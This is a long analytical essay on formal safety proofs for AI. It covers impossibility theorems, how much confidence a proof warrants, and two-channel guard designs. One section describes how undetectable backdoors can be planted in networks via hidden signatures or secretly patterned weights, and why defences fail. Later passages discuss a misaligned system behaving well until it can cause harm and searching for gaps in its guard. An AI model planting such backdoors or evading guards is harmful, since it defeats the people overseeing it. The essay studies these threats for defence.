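Some of the paper's examples fit much better than others. Translating a program from one programming language to another fits best. The specification is mainly that the new program does the same as the old one, and the world model has to describe only the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Allocating a data centre's capacity also fits well, because engineers built the system and can describe its rules.

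Engineers can prove that a self-driving car keeps a safe distance under stated assumptions about its brakes and the behaviour of other drivers, and a monitor can switch to a simpler controller when those assumptions fail. Engineers can't yet prove that the car will recognise everything it encounters.

The example requirement for household robots is that "no harm comes to humans", and for medical advice it is that diagnoses are precise. A verifier can't check either requirement until someone states it mathematically. A hospital could still specify a narrower property, such as a maximum dose for a patient's weight and kidney function. Proving that the system never exceeds that dose would prevent one kind of serious error and leave the diagnosis to other methods.

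The full approach suits a system whose physical behaviour engineers already understand, whose dangerous states they can define with measurements, and which has a safe state to fall back on. An AI system that balances an electricity grid could qualify. Its specification would set limits on frequency, voltage and the load on each line, and a conventional controller could take over if the grid stopped behaving as the model predicts. A long national blackout could kill many people, so even this narrow use could prevent a disaster.

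The climate example meets none of these conditions. Nobody has a climate model accurate enough to certify a large intervention, people disagree about what a healthy ecosystem is, and no backup controller can quickly restore the previous climate. A general-purpose agent that earns money, does research or advises a government is at least as hard to prove safe, because its usefulness depends on actions and effects that nobody listed beforehand.

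## What the impossibility theorems rule out

A poor world model is a practical obstacle that better science may reduce, but some critics claim that safety guarantees for capable AI are mathematically impossible. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, for example, infers from theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Yao calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible".

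People draw three different conclusions from such theorems, and the evidence for them differs greatly:

- No single procedure can verify every program. This is true, and mathematicians have known it since the 1950s.
- No efficient method can check certain networks that an adversary has built. This is true of some simple networks, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold.
- No capable AI system can be safe. None of the theorems proves this.

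### One checker for every program

According to Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. A behavioural property is a fact about what a program does, such as never outputting a password, rather than about its text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

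The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing had shown that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

Now suppose that a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs the word "launch". Here is how to use the checker to find out whether a program *P* stops on an input *x*:

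1. Write a new program *Q* that runs *P* on *x*, hides anything *P* outputs, and then outputs "launch".
2. Give *Q* to the checker. Nobody has to run it.
3. If *P* stops, *Q* goes on to output "launch". If *P* runs forever, *Q* never gets that far. The checker's verdict on *Q* therefore reveals whether *P* stops.

No algorithm can reveal that for every *P* and *x*, so the checker can't exist. For other properties, change the last step of *Q* so that *Q* has the property only if *P* stops. (If a program that runs forever already has the property, use the opposite property.)

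Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program *N* that recommends drug doses, whether *N* ever recommends more than 50 milligrams. But a programmer can add a line that outputs either *N*'s recommendation or 50 milligrams, whichever is smaller. However complicated *N* is, that line is enough to prove that the combined program never recommends more than 50 milligrams.

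A checker may also return "unknown", as incomplete verifiers for neural networks do. Engineers can then rewrite a program until the checker can prove it correct. The builders of seL4 and CompCert succeeded because they wrote their software with the proof in mind.

### Systems built to stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues from Rice's theorem that developers should build systems from a finite set of parts that have the desired property, combining them only in ways that preserve it, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems after training. This method produces an unlimited number of systems, each with a proof that it has the property.

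Halting is the property they emphasise most. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, a computer could in principle run it on all 2^*L* inputs and apply a judge, a function that accepts or rejects each output. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out checking a single network, although the check may take impractically long, as the NP-completeness of exact verification suggests.

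Developers limit how many tokens a language model can generate, which guarantees that it stops. An agent that calls the model in a loop may still run forever unless a counter ends the whole run after a set number of steps.

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking every question about their behaviour is decidable. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer would require a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. That is true if the check tries every possible state, but a proof can cover all the states at once, as the proof about the 50-milligram limit does.

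They also suggest running the judge on every output and replacing any output it rejects with a default that it accepts. Every output then satisfies the judge, but somebody still has to write a judge that captures what people want. They acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned, and that the same method could produce a provably misaligned system.

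Another of their proposals is to give an AI system a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for running time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. This is weaker than an external counter, which doesn't depend on the system's objective. The penalty guarantees a stop only if the system actually maximises that function, which nobody can verify for an arbitrary trained network.

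### A puzzle built around the solver

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can have all of the following properties:

- It is *safe*, meaning that it never makes a false claim. Each of its answers is either correct or "don't know".
- People *trust* it, meaning that they assume it is safe.
- It is an *AGI*, meaning that it can at least sometimes solve any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

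In the simplest version of the proof, *A* is a system that judges whether programs always stop, and it always reaches a verdict. Let *G* be a program that runs *A* on *G*'s own code. If the verdict is "always stops", *G* runs forever. Otherwise *G* stops at once.

1. If *A* gave the verdict "always stops", *G* would run forever and the verdict would be false. A safe system therefore never gives it.
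2. So *G* always stops.
3. People who trust *A* assume that it is safe, so they can go through these steps and prove that *G* stops.
4. *A* can't give that answer, so people can solve a problem that *A* can't.

The proof is valid, but this definition of safety has little to do with harm. A system that accurately explained how to make nerve gas would count as safe. In the 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", terms that fit the theorem much better.

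The result depends on a very strict definition of human-level reasoning, under which a single unsolved puzzle disqualifies a system, even if the puzzle was built around that system. Such a puzzle can also be built around a person. Suppose a machine will stop within the hour unless Alice, a mathematician who never makes a false statement, signs a declaration that it will. Alice can't sign, because her signature would make the declaration false, but her colleagues can, so under this definition Alice is not a human-level reasoner. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

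Retraining, time limits and probabilistic answers don't get around the theorem. A new system trained to handle *G* would have its own version of *G*. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that people can prove in a few lines won't stop within *T* steps, but an accurate system needs almost *T* steps to reach that answer. A system that always halts and gives probabilities that are right to within 25 percentage points must still abstain on some program that provably halts at least 99% of the time.

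The 2026 version also covers deciding whether other programs ever enter "harmful" states. Here too, an accurate and trusted verifier will fail on some case that people can prove. But the theorem assumes that the verifier itself never enters such a state. It therefore limits how well one system can check others, and gives no reason to think that a capable system must do harm.

### Networks with a secret key

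Cryptography gives a better reason to doubt some safety checks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network to decide on loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a secret way to get any application approved by altering it slightly, for example by changing the last few digits of the amount requested.

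One method works on any network and uses a digital signature, a code that anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that checks the application for a hidden valid signature and overrides the network's answer if it finds one. The method relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ.

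Testing the network on three billion random loan applications would correctly show that it almost never misbehaves on such applications, but the company's customers would still get their loans every time. However, an inspector who examined the network's structure might notice the extra component.

Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to hide a backdoor from inspectors who can see all the weights and the training data. It works on a simple network with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. The company draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input then reverses the network's answer. Telling these weights from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) on which some modern encryption relies. But anyone who sees one application before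 and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

An efficient verifier can't distinguish backdoored networks of this type from honest ones. If it never certifies a backdoored network as robust to small changes, it must also refuse to certify nearly all the honest ones, so it is sound but useless for such networks.

The result is a proof of concept. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights would survive gradient descent on all the layers, which is how developers train large models. They also assume that somebody plants the backdoor, and do not show that ordinary training creates one by accident.

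They considered three defences:

- The bank can supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. This makes training considerably more expensive, and it is much harder to apply when the company also provides the expertise.
- The bank can train the network further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. This may fail, because an attacker can convert any network into one with the same outputs whose weights do not change under gradient descent.
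- The bank can add random noise to each application several times and average the results, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the noise is much larger than the secret change. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change, and too much noise makes the network inaccurate.

Defenders have better prospects if the attacker can only supply misleading training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who installs a secret trigger rule entirely through the labels on such examples. If the model can learn the rule from them, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

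Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem. But a defender may not have examples of the trigger before an attack, and having the weights doesn't provide them. The result also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights directly, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to control who can do either.

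The verified barriers described earlier protect better because they don't depend on finding the backdoor. If a shield keeps a truck away from the quarry's edge whatever the network does, it will still do so when someone triggers the backdoor with a secret key.

### The claim that capable systems can't be safe

Jasper Yao's two 2025 papers make the most sweeping claims. Neither names a journal or conference that reviewed it. *The Alignment Trap* describes a computer-checked version of its core theorems as still in progress.

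One of its theorems is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is always true. This fits what other researchers have proved about exact verification. Yao claims that the difficulty also covers practical targets, such as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, for any sufficiently complex system, but for inputs of *m* bits, the proof covers only failure rates below 2^(−*m*). That includes 10⁻⁹ only if *m* is at most 29, which means at most 537 million possible inputs. A computer can try them all, since ChatGPT handled that many messages in about five hours in July 2025. For longer inputs, the theorem doesn't cover a target of 10⁻⁹, and a few billion random tests can give a statistical answer.

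Another theorem states that networks that stay safe by at least a fixed margin occupy zero volume among all possible settings of the weights, so a random search would never find one. The proof relies on the claim that a tiny change to the weights can always push a safe network below the required margin. But it also assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights, which contradicts this claim, because a network above the required margin would then stay above it after any small enough change. Yao's own experiment also suggests that the volume is not zero, since 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety limit chosen for the experiment.

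An axiom of the argument that training can never reach a safe system is a version of this zero-volume claim. To extend the results from perfect safety to small error rates, Yao treats every system that meets a loose limit as also meeting a stricter one. This is backwards, because a system can meet the loose limit and still fail the stricter one.

Two further arguments depend on unrealistic examples. In the first, safe systems are extremely rare because only one possible behaviour counts as safe. If a safety rule instead fixed only the yes-or-no answer to one input, half of all possible behaviours would obey it. In the second, a secret key controls a system's catastrophic outputs, which supposedly makes the danger as hard to detect as the key is to break. But the system fails on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the problem less than once in a million attempts. *The Alignment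 Trap* is right that a system can pass any finite set of tests and still fail on an untested input, but this limit of testing doesn't apply to a proof that covers every input.

Yao (2025) argues in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that any useful network must be full of catastrophes. A universal approximator is a type of network that can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough units. Yao counts as catastrophic every boundary where a unit switches between zero and a positive value, but the output changes continuously across such a boundary and only its rate of change jumps. The small network that compared two thermometers has a boundary wherever the readings are equal, but changing one reading by 0.001 never changes the output by more than 0.001.

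The numerical limits are also inconsistent. In one formula, the share of inputs within a small distance of a boundary correctly falls to zero as the distance does. In another, the share rises towards 100%, which is impossible for a fixed network with a finite number of boundaries. Yao uses the second formula to calculate a maximum safe complexity of 0.000028 for a network with two inputs, where complexity means something like the number of units. The thermometer network has two inputs and two hidden units, so its complexity is about 70,000 times this limit, although its output provably never exceeds 1.

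## How many nines a proof is worth

The proof that the thermometer network's output never exceeds 1 is worth infinitely many nines if it contains no mistakes and describes the network people actually run. Nobody can be completely certain of both, and that doubt limits how many nines anyone can claim.

### The risk that an argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this doubt does to a very low estimate of risk. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Either *A* is true or it isn't, so

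P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report can provide only P(*X* if *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The reader's estimate of the risk is then

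10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

a thousand times the figure in the report.

If the argument is a proof that the catastrophe can't happen, the first term is zero and all the risk is in the second. Since multiplying probabilities adds nines,

nines a proof is worth = nines of confidence in the proof + nines of safety if the proof is wrong.

In the example, the total is 3 + 3 = 6. A better theorem raises this total only if it raises one of the two numbers being added.

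Doubt about an argument can mean that the true risk is lower as well as higher when the estimate is 30%, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Ord and colleagues argue that some risks can still be acceptable even though every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, since both would have to fail. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance they are wrong and readers should take the report's figure at face value, the other 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report.

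The physicist Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If confidence in the analysis is four nines, a claim of forty nines needs another 36 from reasons that would hold even if the analysis were flawed. The analysis did include some protection against such a flaw. Its first argument was that black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge. Natural collisions would also have produced black holes that kept their charge, and if these were dangerous, they would already have destroyed the Earth. If black holes could lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also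 have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

### How often careful arguments are wrong

Nobody keeps good statistics on flawed safety arguments, so Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other careful work. The figures date from 2008 or earlier.

| Work | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in MEDLINE, a medical database | Formal retraction | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones | Formal retraction (estimate) | 0.1–1% |
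| Drugs given in hospitals | Wrong dose | 1–2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | Flawed, mostly by rounding or copying | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | Errors found by auditors | about 88% |

Journals retract some papers for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. They conclude that a typical scientific argument has more than a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

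A machine-checked proof should be more reliable than a spreadsheet, but only in some respects. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, in the model of the particular case, and in the background theory. A proof checker removes nearly all errors of calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A proof checker would not have helped them, because their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy.

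The safety case for an earlier collider, in New York State, had a similar gap. One influential analysis put the risk that the machine would turn the planet into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival of natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held despite the flaw.

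Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest how an assessor might break down the doubt that remains after software has been proved correct. For a small, simple program, they consider a total of about one in 1,000 plausible. Most of that covers the possibility that the formal statements don't express what the engineers meant, or that the running code differs from the verified description. They allow about one in 10,000 for a fault in the proof tools. The total excludes mistaken requirements, which they regard as the main source of failure in many safety-critical systems. These numbers are expert judgements, not measurements, and the bugs that testers found around verified server software suggest that larger systems deserve more doubt.

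### What 99% confidence guarantees

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per use, and says nothing more about the rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) calculated how high the probability of failure on the next use could be, given only this statement.

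1. Let *y* be the claimed rate and *x* the doubt, here 10⁻⁹ and 0.01.
2. If the claim is true, the worst possible rate is *y*. This case has probability 1 − *x*.
3. If the claim is false, the worst possibility is that the system fails every time. This case has probability *x*.
4. The probability of failure on the next use is therefore at most

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With these numbers the bound is 0.010000001, or two nines, and almost all of it is doubt.

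The question arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose main shutdown system runs on software. Experts could not agree that the software failed at most once in 10,000 demands, so the assessors accepted a limit of once in 1,000, which was enough given the station's simpler backup system. Some people reasoned that fair confidence in the 1-in-10,000 limit made the 1-in-1,000 limit practically certain. By the formula, such certainty requires 99.91% confidence in the 1-in-10,000 limit. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) likewise calls it "dangerously misleading" to treat 99% confidence in a failure rate as near certainty.

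The two-nines bound improves quickly once the system is in use, because a system that always fails would fail on its first use. After *n* uses without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a fault that causes failure about once in *n* uses. The table applies the method of Bishop and colleagues to 99% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹.

| Uses without a failure | Highest probability of failure on the next use | Nines |
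|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 in 400 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1 in 27,000 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.7 million | 6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 210 million | 8.3 |

After a million successes, an observer with no prior opinion would put the risk of failure on the next use at about one in a million. The expert's confidence therefore adds more than two nines to what the record alone supports. But the bounds apply only to the next use, and Bishop and colleagues warn against multiplying them to predict risk over a longer period, because the worst case for one use is generally not the worst case for many.

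It is very pessimistic to assume that a system always fails if its proof is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace that assumption with a fallback limit. If the system would fail at most once in 1,000 uses even with a wrong proof, 99% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ gives a risk of about one in 100,000 per use. That is five nines, two from the confidence and three from the fallback limit. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a similar example for new airliners. If nine models in ten have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, but the tenth has a 1% chance, a passenger on a newly certified model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight.

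Strigini adds that safety analyses often contain evidence for a weaker backup claim. This evidence would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators are right to want it because it limits the risk while the system is new. For an AI system, evidence that a guard's failure could lose at most a day's transfers may be more useful than a stronger theorem about the guard.

### A world model that is wrong once in a million steps

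Dalrymple and colleagues address this sort of doubt in a footnote to their proposal for guaranteed safe AI. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *e* at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system will meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is one in a million and *n* is a million, this is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. For a 99% guarantee over the same period, the model can be wrong at most once in 100 million steps, and for nine nines, at most once in 10¹⁵.

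The formula assumes that the limit *e* applies at each step, no matter how long the model has been right. If *e* is only an average over all possible histories, the guaranteed figure is 1 − *ne*, which is zero here.

The 37% is a lower limit, and the actual chance of success may be far higher, because most errors in a model do no harm. If only one error in 1,000 leads to a violation, the rate of harmful errors is one in a billion per step, and the chance of completing a million steps without a violation rises to 99.9%. A model built to overstate danger makes harmful errors even rarer. But somebody has to justify the one-in-1,000 figure with evidence from outside the proof.

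Not all errors accumulate in this way. A model of a warehouse may go wrong at random, for instance when a sensor misreads a distance, and this can happen at any step. But if its builders forgot that the floor is sometimes wet, the model was wrong from the start. If there is a 1% chance of such an omission and no other source of error, the guarantee is 99% for any number of steps. An assessor needs an estimate for both kinds of error.

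Approving the system for short periods reduces the risk from random errors only if engineers learn something between approvals. If they approve it a hundred times for 10,000 steps each, with a 99% guarantee every time, the guarantees multiply to 37% over the full million steps.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's theory of possible perfection is the best reply to this doubt. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and fails on a fraction *p*A of demands. Channel B is so simple, and its engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may never fail. The probability that B is imperfect is *p*B.

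1. The system can fail on a demand only if A fails on that demand and B is imperfect.
2. Whether B is perfect is a fact about B as a whole, and doesn't vary from one demand to the next.
3. So if *p*A and *p*B are known, A's failure on this demand is no evidence about whether B is perfect.
4. The probability that the system fails on a random demand is therefore at most

*p*A × *p*B.

Littlewood and Rushby can validly multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B has any fault, but they could not multiply the two channels' failure rates. If both channels fail occasionally, a demand that defeats A is probably difficult, so B is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Rushby also assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This is pessimistic for a nuclear reactor but sensible for an AI system, since a network that looks for gaps in its guard may well find one.

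Misunderstandings that affect both channels, such as a requirement that everybody got wrong, need a separate allowance *C*, like the one for common-cause failure in a stack of safeguards. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻⁵ realistic for *C*, and 10⁻³ for each of the other two numbers. The bound is then

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about five nines per demand. With one in 10,000 for each channel the product falls to 10⁻⁸, but *C* keeps the total at five nines. Littlewood and Rushby say that this either makes their method inadequate for aircraft and trains or should make people sceptical of claims far beyond five nines. Either way, a developer who lets the same AI model write the specification for the guard and control the machine has probably increased *C*.

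The product applies to one demand, and Littlewood and Rushby leave longer periods aside. Over *n* independent demands, an imperfect B lets the system fail as soon as A fails once, so without *C* the total risk is at most

*p*B × (1 − (1 − *p*A)ⁿ).

| Demands | Total risk, with *p*A = *p*B = 1 in 1,000 | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 6.0 |
| 30 | 1 in 34,000 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 3.2 |
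| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |

A reactor that needs an emergency shutdown once a year for 30 years keeps much of the benefit of having two channels, but an AI agent whose guard checks a million actions keeps none of it, so its safety depends entirely on whether the guard is perfect. The same is true from the first demand if the network has bad aims and tries to cause harm whenever it can, because *p*A is then close to 1. Still, the total risk never exceeds one in 1,000, however many demands there are, whereas with an ordinary failure rate per use it would keep growing with each demand.

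### What past use adds to a proof

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines a belief that a system may be free of faults with a record of failure-free use. Let *P* be the probability, before any use, that the system has no faults. If it has faults, suppose it fails with an unknown probability *q* on each use. The method, an example of conservative Bayesian inference, updates this belief as evidence arrives but assumes the value of *q* that makes the prediction worst.

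Suppose *P* is 0.9 and the system has completed *t* uses without a failure. To find the chance that it completes another *t*:

1. Let *s* = (1 − *q*)ᵗ, the chance that a faulty system gets through *t* uses.
2. The chance of getting through the first *t* uses is 0.9 + 0.1*s*, and the chance of getting through all 2*t* is 0.9 + 0.1*s*².
3. Since the first *t* uses went well, the chance for the next *t* is

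*R* = (0.9 + 0.1*s*²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1*s*).

4. If *s* is near 0, the past uses would have exposed the fault. If *s* is near 1, the fault is too rare to matter. The lowest value of *R* lies in between, where *s*² + 18*s* − 9 = 0.
5. The solution is *s* = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487, and *R* is then 0.974.

So the system has at least a 97.4% chance of getting through as many uses again, whatever its faults are like, as long as *q* stays the same. An observer with no prior opinion would give it 50%. The prior belief alone is worth one nine, and the record raises that to 1.6. If the next period is longer or shorter than the past one, the same method gives these results:

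| Future use compared with past use | Lowest chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.96% |
| One tenth | 99.6% |
| Equal | 97.4% |
| Ten times | 92.7% |
| A hundred times | 90.5% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

Growth in use weakens the guarantee. Requests to Google's Gemini app recently grew sevenfold in one year. If use grows at that rate every year, next year's use will be about six times all earlier use combined, and the guarantee for that year is 93.6%.

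If there is a 90% chance that a system has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it never fails, however long it is used. No finite test alone can support that claim. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants eight nines of reliability over a system's whole life, and assumes that any fault will cause a failure in that time, needs eight nines of confidence that the system has no faults.

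Assuming the worst value of *q*, rather than treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, makes a large difference. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the worst-case assumption guarantees a 97.4% chance of another 1,000, while the equal-likelihood assumption gives 99.994%. The second figure is overconfident, though the assumption behind it seems cautious because it makes a faulty system fail half the time on average. That assumption gives little initial probability to faults that rarely cause failures, which are the ones that survive testing.

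The value of *P* needs its own evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest looking at earlier products of the same process, or at the share of faults that a verification method is known to catch. Organisations seldom have such data, and nobody can be sure that an old product had no faults rather than very rare ones. By the rule for a method that has always succeeded so far, a *P* of 0.9 requires eight comparable faultless products and a *P* of 0.999 requires 998. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing experimentally whether the theory describes how certification works. This is difficult because certified software should be so good that neither later checks nor actual use reveals any faults.

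A single failure proves that the system has faults, so *P* drops to zero and the guarantee disappears. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic. When a product with a reputation for perfection fails because of its design, its owners usually withdraw it, and the repaired version is a new product that needs a new argument.

### What an AI system would need

Past use supports a prediction only if the system stays the same, and developers retrain networks often. Littlewood and Wright calculated how much more testing a system needs after a repair. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If it fails on the 1,000th and engineers fix the fault, they should require another 5,635 failure-free demands instead of 4,602, because an early failure suggests that the system is of poor quality. A developer who repeats the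 original test after each repair will eventually pass by luck, even if none of the repairs works.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, study how to combine statistical evidence with claims that a system is an improvement. Such a claim is hard to support for a retrained network. It is easier to support for a verified guard, because the guard can stay the same while developers replace the network behind it. The guard's probability of being fault-free also carries over if the new network's requests fall within the range the proof covers, but its operating record may not, because the new network may make requests that the old one never made.

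The conditions of use must also stay the same. Suppose a fault can cause a failure only after some change, such as an agent gaining access to a power grid or somebody using a secret trigger. A faulty system would then get through every use before the change and might fail at the first opportunity afterwards. The worst-case chance of no failure would stay at *P*, or 90% in the example, even after a century of perfect behaviour before the change. This formalises the worry that a system with bad aims might behave well until it has a chance to do harm. Unlike a record of failure-free use, a proof that holds whatever the network does addresses that worry.

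Finally, people have to be able to survive a failure in the early period, when the guarantee depends almost entirely on confidence in the proof. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini note that industries introduce new critical systems in small numbers and watch them closely. Aviation can do this because people can still ground the fleet after an early crash. An AI developer can do something similar by starting with few copies, little access and low limits on what each copy can do. But a good record under tight restrictions is weak evidence of how the system will behave without them, so the developer has to relax them in steps small enough that people could survive a failure at any step.

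If a first failure could kill everyone, there is no such early period, and safety in the first year has to come from confidence in the proof and from whatever would limit the harm if the proof were wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider three nines of confidence attainable for simple software. Meeting Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year would then require five more nines from protections that still work when the proof is wrong.
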